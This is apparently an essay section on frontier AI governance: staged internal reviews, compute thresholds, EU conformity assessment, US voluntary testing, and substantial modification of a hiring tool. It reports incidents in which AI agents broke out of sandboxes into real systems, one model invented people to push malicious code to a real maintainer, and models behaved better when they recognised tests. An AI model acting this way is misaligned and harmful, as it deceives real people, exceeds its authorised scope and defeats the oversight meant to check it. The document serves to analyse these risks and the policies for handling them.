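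The pauses show that a company can stop itself at considerable cost, but also how much depends on its own judgement. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). No law required anyone outside the company to agree before training resumed. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

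### A review before each widening of access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a more lasting arrangement. It divides a model's life into three stages, and OpenAI must review both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments with no internet access | Containment and monitoring |
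| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work and outside the isolation | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's own training, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI contains a new model first, which makes sense because the company accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) to prevent harm during research. Before giving employees access, it tests whether the model tries to get round security limits. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would have acted, and measures how easily monitors can follow the model. For example, a model that writes out a plan to cheat before cheating is easier to monitor than one that cheats without doing so.

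The reviews are internal, however. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The committee has shown some independence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), but those requests concerned releases. Under the November scheme, outside testing of the most capable models also comes just before public release, although OpenAI describes the earlier move to staff use as a major change in risk. An outside assessor would probably add most at that earlier point.

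A pilot scheme may help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site on the company's premises.

Even a strict review between stages would have missed both the Hugging Face incident and the September incident, because they arose during research, before the first review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add a check during training. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as a goal and does not claim to have them.

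### What an outsider could check

Much of what went wrong in 2026 is easier to check than a model's character. An assessor can list the runs in progress and see which have monitors. She can have a team try to break out of the sandbox and record how often they succeed. She can work out from the alert log how long staff took to respond.

Coverage is the first thing to check because it limits everything else. If violations are equally common everywhere, monitors that cover 70% of the activity in which a model could do damage, and catch 90% of the violations within it, catch 63% of all violations (0.7 × 0.9). The true figure could be lower, since an agent that looks for ways around its limits is more likely to succeed where no monitor is running. In September, coverage was adequate and detection was quick, but the response was slow. A company that reported only its detection rate would have looked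 good in both September and the period before July.

These checks also have limits. A good result applies only to the sandbox as it was on the day of the attack, and engineers change it constantly. A published list of holes would help thieves, so the assessor may have to give the details to the company and a public authority and publish only a summary. The checks also do not establish whether the model would behave well if it got out. They are still worth doing, because the developer has the information and the power to act at this stage, while its mistakes also harm others, such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

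### Computing thresholds and the duty to notify

Whether the law applies to a model in training depends mainly on how much computing power the developer uses. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission about models that reach 10^25 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would apply to models above 10^26 operations, as California's law already does.

A developer can estimate the figure in advance with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives

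6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

The developer of this model would have to notify the Commission, probably before training began. Early notice gives the AI Office time to prepare questions, but it does not establish whether the model is dangerous or whether the sandbox is sound. The developer can start training without waiting for an answer.

The same model falls just below the American threshold of 10^26. Suppose the developer adds a round of reinforcement learning that uses 5% more computing power, and the model becomes far better at breaking into computers. The bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting one large run into two, but the total here rises only to 9.45 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. In the EU, the developer has already notified the Commission, and the new round does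 not trigger a second notice.

OpenAI's prototype suggests that this problem is real. 日本時事新聞 reports that it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI described it as more capable. Size differs from training computation, but both measure what goes into a model rather than what it can do. Neither measures how the developer runs the model afterwards. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and such a team can do things that a single copy cannot.

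Training also becomes more efficient every year, so a given ability needs less computation, and a threshold would have to fall to keep covering it. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This protects small companies from a rule that spreads to ordinary models, but it misses dangerous models that need little computation to train. EU law is more flexible because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it, although the Commission has to learn about the model first.

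Thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which companies to supervise, because they are easy to apply, hard to dispute, and in practice pick out the companies with the largest research programmes. However, they are a poor guide to when those companies should be assessed.

### Evaluations at set points during development

Evaluations during training can catch a jump in ability that a computing threshold misses. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already recommended in 2023 that developers set risk thresholds beforehand and be prepared to pause development if the matching safeguards were not ready.

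The EU's Code of Practice commits developers that sign it to doing this. A developer chooses trigger points in advance, such as a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a widening of access. At each trigger point, it runs a lighter evaluation than the full one required before release. If the developer in the example above tested for hacking ability after every round of reinforcement learning, it would discover the change within days.

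How well this works depends on the trigger points. If the developer ties them to computation alone and sets one at every doubling, the 5% round falls between two of them and triggers no assessment. It would be better to assess the model after any training round meant to improve a dangerous skill, and whenever it is given new tools. The Code lets the developer choose the trigger points but requires it to explain the choice. Automated tests also tend to check for known dangers, and nobody had written a test for the kind of failures that OpenAI's long-task model had.

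Outsiders see little during this stage. The developer runs the evaluations, and the AI Office normally receives its full report on a model around the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office may receive no such report on a prototype that the developer will never sell, such as the one in the Hugging Face incident, because the EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market and the AI Act exempts much research before that.

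### Periodic reports on internal use

California's frontier law, SB 53, was the first American law to deal directly with internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Illinois adopted the same duty, and the FRONTIER bill would extend it nationwide. The bill also sets three months as the default, but developers would need the Under Secretary's agreement to change the schedule.

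This duty covers models that a company never releases, which the EU's rules may not. It also makes the company write down what could go wrong inside it, and gives the government a series of documents to compare. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. The report treats the law as a way to learn about risks before writing stricter rules, and even a thin summary is useful for that purpose.

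A quarterly summary is a slow safeguard. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in early July, OpenAI staff decided on 7 August that Astra might be critically capable, and an agent reached the internet on 20 September. These events fell within 12 weeks, so a single summary could have covered all three, and the government would then have learned about the July break-in only after the September incident.

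The company also writes the summary itself and has some freedom to decide what it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European laws, applies to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model evades its overseers. The FRONTIER bill does not define internal use, so a company could class a sandbox test as development and leave out the setting in which the Hugging Face incident arose. The bill also defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and an ordinary break-in falls far below that threshold.

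Incident reports partly make up for the delay. The bill would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights. California's definition, as signed in 2025, covers these two events only if they lead to death or bodily injury. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July incident under the bill, but it is doubtful that Californian law required it to. The bill's definition is clearly better, because such reports are meant to help people learn from an escape before it injures anyone.

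The bill would go further for the very largest developers by having government-licensed assessors examine their internal use as well. The federal government now offers only a voluntary review process, and Axios reported in August that its details were not public.

### Whether to regulate uses, companies or models

Some people think governments should regulate how AI is used and leave its development alone. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, advises focusing on deployers. A general-purpose model has no specific use during training, so a supervisor has to guess at harms that depend on what others later choose to do with it. A hospital regulator, by contrast, knows what a bad diagnosis looks like. Supervising research also gives officials influence over what scientists may study, and guesses about harm are a weak basis for granting such a serious power.

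A related view is that society should concentrate on withstanding AI's harms. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They think AI is transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they expect changes in people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. Resilience has the great advantage of working against any model, including a stolen one or one from a country with no supervision. If openly available models catch up with the best within months, supervising a few companies gains only a little time, which society should use to repair its defences.

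The Hugging Face incident supports the case for both supervision before release and resilience. No customer had used the models, so a law regulating only uses could have applied only to the developer, and only after the break-in. Hugging Face's own staff caught and stopped the intruder, which shows the value of resilience. But Hugging Face is an AI company with a capable security team, and a small hospital might not have noticed the intruder. Resilience also takes years to build, while OpenAI could begin to cut its research systems off from the internet within weeks. I see no good reason to choose between resilience and supervision before release.

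Others would supervise the company as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that the law identify large developers by features of the business, such as research spending, and then look at how the company manages risk across all its work. The events of 2026 fit this argument well, because the sandboxes, monitoring and rules for responding to alerts served many models at once, and no scheme built around releases would have listed the model behind the July incident. A supervisor of the company would have had reason to ask about all of its research.

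The main objection is that spending and revenue are imperfect signs of danger. A small team could build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by further training a model that someone else has published. A company with excellent procedures can also produce a model that behaves badly, and inspecting the procedures would not reveal this.

This leads others to supervise each model. Some models are more dangerous than others, and only tests on a particular model can measure its danger. In August, for example, OpenAI reserved its strictest controls for Astra and its cyber models. A rule that treated everything in the company alike would either burden harmless work or be too lax for Astra. Testing a model also gives a more definite result than judging a company's culture.

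It is often unclear what counts as one model. A developer saves many versions during training, combines models in teams and gives them new tools, and each change can alter what the system does. The July incident involved more than one model. If every version needed its own approval, the supervisor would either hold up all research or approve versions without examining them. Testing a model also does not fix weaknesses in its sandbox.

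During development, supervisors should focus on the company rather than on individual models. They should be able to inspect its sandboxes, monitoring and response to alerts whether or not any model is near release. Tests on particular models, run at sensible trigger points, should determine how strict the controls must be and which models need the tightest containment. This would mean little extra supervision for the hiring vendor.

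The American laws already come close to this mixture, because they cover companies based on both the models they train and the size of their business. The FRONTIER bill would require quarterly reports on internal use, but only from developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only internally would fail the revenue test, and so be exempt from the one duty written for internal use. Congress could close this gap by basing that duty on spending alone.

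## Assessment before release

The hiring vendor and the developer of the model its tool uses must both check their products before release, but the checks have little in common. The vendor follows a legal procedure that has a fixed list of requirements and ends with a signed declaration. The developer runs experiments to find out how dangerous its model could be and how well the safeguards work, then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. In both cases, the company selling the product does most of the assessment itself.

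### Conformity assessment step by step

From December 2027 the vendor will need a conformity assessment for its tool. The vendor first decides whether the tool is high-risk. Under the AI Act, a system for a listed use does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The provider makes this judgement itself and must record its reasons. The ranking tool does not qualify for this exception, because any listed system that profiles people counts as high-risk.

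The vendor then has to meet the Act's requirements for the tool. It must identify foreseeable harms, reduce them and test whether its measures work. Its data must satisfy Article 10. The tool must log its own operation, let recruiters understand and override the rankings, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The vendor must also give retailers usable instructions.

The evidence goes into a technical file, which covers the tool's purpose, design, data and known limits. The file must include signed and dated test reports and figures for the tool's accuracy for the specific groups of people it will rank. An authority can then check, even two years later, what the vendor knew when it sold the tool.

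The vendor also needs a quality management system, which concerns the company rather than the tool. This is a set of written procedures for tasks such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, including who is responsible for each.

In the assessment, the vendor's own staff check that the quality system meets the Act, that the file shows that the tool complies, and that the vendor built the tool as the file describes. The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the tool complies. It adds the CE mark, which toys and electrical goods also carry, and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the file and the declaration for ten years.

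As with data, the Act sets no pass mark for fairness. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the tool shortlists 30% of suitable applicants under 50 and 22% of suitable older ones. The vendor has to record the gap and deal with it, but it decides how small the gap must become before the tool can go on sale, and it loses money every month it spends on improvements.

Self-assessment still has some value. A vendor that has to record an eight-point gap will find it hard to claim later that it did not know, and a false declaration can lead to fines. But these pressures work only if someone eventually reads the assessment.

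### Which systems need an outside body

The outside assessor in EU law is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has followed official standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
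| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as software in medical devices | Normally a notified body, under the product's own law |

The provider alone assesses systems in seven of the eight listed areas. Makers of face-recognition software can also avoid assessment by an outside body once there are official standards for them to follow. Cars and aircraft fall under separate laws, which require a public authority to approve a design before anyone can sell it.

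A notified body can examine the training and testing data, run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it, and, as a last resort, demand access to the trained model. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot sell the system.

This division follows the history of regulation more closely than the level of danger. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires an outside assessment, so medical software kept its existing assessors, while hiring software had none. According to the Act's preamble, the division is a starting position, chosen because existing certifiers know product safety but not these other risks. That was a fair reason in 2024, because if the EU had required thousands of outside assessments from bodies that did not exist, vendors would have waited in a queue or bought certificates from people with little idea what to look for.

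The reason weakens with time, however, and early outside scrutiny is more valuable in hiring because mistakes are harder to notice. When software misreads a scan, the patient's illness will often reveal the mistake. But a rejected applicant seldom learns that a tool ranked her low, and the retailer never finds out how well she would have done the job. An outside assessor could check the test data and rerun the main accuracy and bias tests, leaving the quality system to the vendor.

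### What evaluators test in a frontier model

Frontier developers test for a few severe dangers, mainly that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, or that people could lose control of it. They have no list of requirements to test against because nobody knows in advance what customers will do with the model.

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, so evaluators switch off its filters, give it tools and allow it many attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent gets a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. For biological weapons, evaluators may instead compare how well people do on related laboratory tasks with and without the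 model's help. A poor score in either kind of test can mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the evaluators did not find the best way to bring it out.

To test safeguards, evaluators leave the protections on and try to get past them, for example by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. They record how often they succeed and how many hours of expert work it takes.

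The developer needs to test both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. A model that cannot help with a serious attack is fairly safe even with weak filters, while one that can help may still be fit to offer through an API if its filters hold up well. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can remove the safeguards, so the decision to publish has to rest on the capability tests.

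Alignment tests check whether a model will do harm of its own accord. AISI considers this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capability, because the evaluator has to establish what the model will actually do given the opportunity. It describes the tests as still at an early stage.

The developer then writes a safety report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, this report goes to the AI Office and must describe the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer can send an interim version then and complete it up to 15 working days later, so the AI Office may not receive the full justification until after release. California's law requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new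 frontier model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use any.

### Independent external evaluators under the Code

The Code of Practice goes further than California. Developers that sign it must test any model with systemic risk before release and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators need good information security and expertise in the particular danger. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. This last rule is useful because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them well.

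The developer can do without outside assessors in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

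The exception for similar models avoids duplicate work when a developer releases a smaller or cheaper variant of a model that outsiders have already examined. But the comparison relies heavily on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can behave differently when given tools and a long task.

The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse. Few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, so a developer may search in good faith and find no evaluator. The search may also fail because the developer offered too little money or access. Under the Code, the developer should allow for the uncertainty. This is right in principle, but the developer weighs that uncertainty itself, with a launch date approaching. Whenever a developer relies on this exception, the AI Office should ask to see the terms of its call for evaluators. A later section discusses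 how to keep evaluators independent of the companies that pay them.

### Voluntary government testing in the United States

The American federal government tests some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had voluntary arrangements with major developers before April 2026. It concentrated on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). That April, Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials in Washington. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order.

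The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals only with hacking ability. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

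Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the model is released to other trusted partners, which may be weeks before its public release. Press reports, including Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), usually describe the period as ending at public release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

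The agencies had until 1 August to turn this into a working framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the administration had decided to show the framework only to participating companies, although it is not classified. The public therefore does not know who counts as a trusted partner or what confidentiality terms the government accepts. The official also did not say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

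Accounts differ on who has seen the framework. According to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies were at a meeting on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out, and describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, as *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed with screenshots.

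Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the government published its test questions, they would end up in training data and might show attackers which attacks the government fears. These risks don't apply to the length of the access period, the criteria for trusted partners, or the procedure when a test goes badly. Smaller developers need this information to prepare, and a rival's customers may want to know why a competitor received a powerful model first.

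In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that in the classified part of the assessment, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that existing government-funded research centres whose staff can work in secure facilities should assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take time, but it would provide a second opinion without making anything sensitive public.

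### Whether a check can work without the power to block

A gate that opens by itself after 30 days is arguably no gate. If federal testers find something alarming on day 29, nothing in the order prevents the developer from proceeding on day 30. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer five. Most other release checks for AI are no stronger:

| Check | Who examines | Can the examiner stop the release? |
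|---|---|---|
| EU procedure for most listed uses | The provider | Only by deciding not to sell |
| EU procedure with a notified body | The notified body | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and external evaluators | The evaluators cannot; the AI Office can restrict a model under its own powers |
| US voluntary review | Federal agencies | Not under the June order |

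The American government has more power than the table shows. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by applying export controls, and worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again. A developer that knows this will take a tester's warning seriously, regardless of the order's terms. But export controls are a poor way to control releases, because nobody designed them for this purpose and a company that has not seen the criteria cannot predict when the government will use them.

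Early access can also make a public release less dangerous without blocking or delaying it. A bank or water utility that gets a model highly skilled at hacking a month before everyone else can use it to find and fix holes in its own software. This may be the best argument for the order, but it depends on how well the government chooses the partners, and its selection method is among the details it has not published.

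An evaluator who cannot block a release needs its findings to reach people who can put pressure on the developer. Under the Code, the developer normally passes external evaluators' reports to the AI Office, which can act on them. Publishing the findings can also embarrass a company into delaying the release. Federal testers who report in secret to officials with no formal power over the release have to rely on the developer's goodwill or the threat of action under an unrelated law.

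Giving the government a veto would fix this but have serious drawbacks. Officials who would be blamed for an attack but not for a delay might hold back useful models for years, and a president could use the power against companies he disliked. A secret threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but under a compulsory one a developer could be blocked from releasing a product by a rule it had never read.

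Deciding what happens when testing time runs out would solve much of the problem. Most models should still be released, but the developer should have to publish which tests were unfinished so that customers do not mistake an incomplete test for a pass. The few models that their own developers rate at the highest level of danger should not be released until testing is finished. An understaffed agency could then delay only a handful of releases, and the developers of those models would have a strong reason to hand them over early.

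### Where release begins

All these checks depend on a release date, but developers now let people use their models in several ways before announcing them. The EU's AI Act uses the date a company places the system or model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges. Before then, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development. A separate exemption covers systems and models that exist only for scientific research.

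The exemption for testing is necessary because a vendor can't keep a complete technical file for a tool it is still designing, and a university shouldn't need a declaration of conformity for an experiment. But the exemption is based on the assumption that testing happens away from the public, so the Act doesn't extend it to testing in real-world conditions.

On a public comparison site, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers use these sites to try out unannounced models. The danger to visitors is small because they know they are taking part in a test and usually get only text. But a model that thousands of strangers can use for free looks very much like one that its developer has supplied for use, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption. Developers should at least run the capability tests before putting a model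 on such a site, because visitors can ask for help with a weapon there too.

In a live trial, a company sends a share of its real users to a new version and compares the results. If retailers receive 400,000 applications a month through the hiring tool, a trial on 5% of them ranks 20,000 people, some of whom will miss out on a job they would otherwise have got. If a tool for a listed use is not yet on the market, the Act allows real-world testing, but the vendor must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, obtain the applicants' informed consent, be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions, and normally finish within six months. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the vendor may treat the plan as approved unless national law provides otherwise. If the tool is already on sale, the vendor must instead determine whether the new version differs enough to need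 a fresh assessment, which the next section covers.

A private preview gives a model to invited customers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through an invitation-based programme for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) used in the public model, Fable 5. Protection therefore depends on the choice of customers. Such a preview has few users but a more dangerous product, so a check at general release would come too late. The American order handles this better than much of the debate about it, because its 30-day period comes before the first release to partners.

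### When the developer judges its own tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished flagship model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

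But the same company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. A developer with less public attention or less money might release the same model, and the June order would not stop it.

### The UK test that reached real people

Outside evaluators can make serious mistakes too. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models on two cyber ranges. It had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice, so that the models could download the tools they needed.

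In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions outside the test against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

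No one had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI had not told them to avoid deception either, because it thought models with alignment training did not need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, which probably led the agents to try other routes. But agents also went outside the test in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

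The test uncovered behaviour that AISI had never seen so clearly in the real world, in a model that Anthropic had put on the market by June. Earlier checks had evidently not prepared anyone for it. But AISI, a government evaluator, also exposed an uninvolved volunteer programmer to an attack, the same mistake OpenAI had made that month. An outside evaluator who removes a model's safeguards needs containment as strong as the developer's, and somebody should check that containment too. AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun to build live monitoring, and iTnews reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour.

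The rate for Mythos 5 was 9 in 43, or 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to others. The conditions were also unusual, so 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model's ordinary tasks would end this way.

### Models that recognise a test

Release checks rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Models increasingly detect signs of a test, such as an artificial company name or a network with no ordinary traffic, and may act differently when they do.

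Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 10% × 20%, or 2%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5%. The successor will look four times safer, although it misbehaves just as often in real use.

A similar dispute followed the UK incident. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The attack rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Evaluators could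 look only at runs in which the model never mentions a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replays of the original test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

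Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model thought nobody was real. They are right, because the model could form the same belief in real use. An agent that can convince itself that a real maintainer is fictional is dangerous whether or not the belief is sincere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise treats the nine runs as a question about the model's alignment, not only about AISI's settings.

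Even a model that never detects that it is being tested can pass a test by luck. If a model goes outside its instructions in 1% of runs, there is about a 65% chance (0.99^43) that 43 independent runs will show no example. Evaluators need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even after 43 clean runs, the true rate could be nearly 7% at the 95% confidence level. Long agent tasks can take hours each, so within 30 days evaluators may manage hundreds of runs but seldom the tens of thousands needed to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. After release, a model that performs a million tasks a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily.

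## Updates after release: when a new assessment is needed

An assessment before release covers only the version the assessor examined. The vendor of the hiring tool may replace that version within weeks to repair a fault, add a function or switch to a better model. Vendors would put off repairs if every update needed a new assessment, but if none did, a vendor could have a modest tool assessed and later turn it into a very different one. EU law uses the concept of a substantial modification to determine which updates need a new assessment. The FRONTIER bill uses the same term for frontier models but gives it a different meaning.

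### The EU test

Article 3(23) of the AI Act applies to changes that somebody makes after a system has gone on the market or into use. It comes down to two questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight? Or does it alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If it does either, it is a substantial modification.

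A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 43*, this applies even if the current deployer just keeps using the system. A retailer that substantially modifies its own copy of the tool is therefore not exempt, even if it never sells that copy.

The concept comes from EU product law. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), another paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as a new product if it meets three criteria:

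- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Somebody supplies the product or puts it into service.

A workshop that fits a saw with a much stronger motor and then sells the saw would probably meet all three conditions. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The Blue Guide also limits the burden of a new assessment, because it does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests on anything the modification did not affect.

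The AI Act's definition has no equivalent of the second criterion. A change counts if it affects compliance, whether or not it raises the risk, and it is unclear how much a change must do to "affect" compliance. On a narrow reading, only a change that makes the system break a requirement counts. Providers are already barred from selling such a system, so the rule would add very little. On a wide reading, a change to any property that the Act regulates counts, including accuracy, so nearly every retraining would need a new assessment.

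The Act's preamble supports the wide reading. Under *Recital 128*, as published on the European Commission's website, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, for example a change of operating system. CERRE suggests a middle course, in which a change counts if it adds functions that bring new or greater risks, or if it significantly affects the system's performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. This is the most workable reading, although the word "significantly" does not appear in the definition.

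Article 43(4) has a rule for systems that continue to learn in use, such as a tool that adjusts its rankings whenever a recruiter rejects a suggestion. Changes that result from this learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. According to the preamble, the provider must also have assessed them.

This rule is stricter than the first question of the general test. A vendor can "foresee" retraining in a single sentence, whereas the provider of a learning system has to define, document and assess the changes. It would be odd to require less of a vendor that retrains its tool by hand every quarter than of one whose tool adapts automatically. It would be better for authorities to apply the stricter standard to both.

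### Six changes to the hiring tool

CERRE's paper describes a case much like that of the hiring tool. A retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a set profile of skills. Either the retailer or the vendor then changes the tool.

| Change | Made by | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool also evaluates employees for promotion, using performance reviews and attendance records | Retailer | Very likely |
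| The tool also analyses videos that candidates send in | Retailer | Very likely |
| The tool ranks candidates for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Open |
| Staff retrain the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Open |
| Staff change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Open |
| A newer general-purpose model replaces the one underneath the tool | Vendor | Open |

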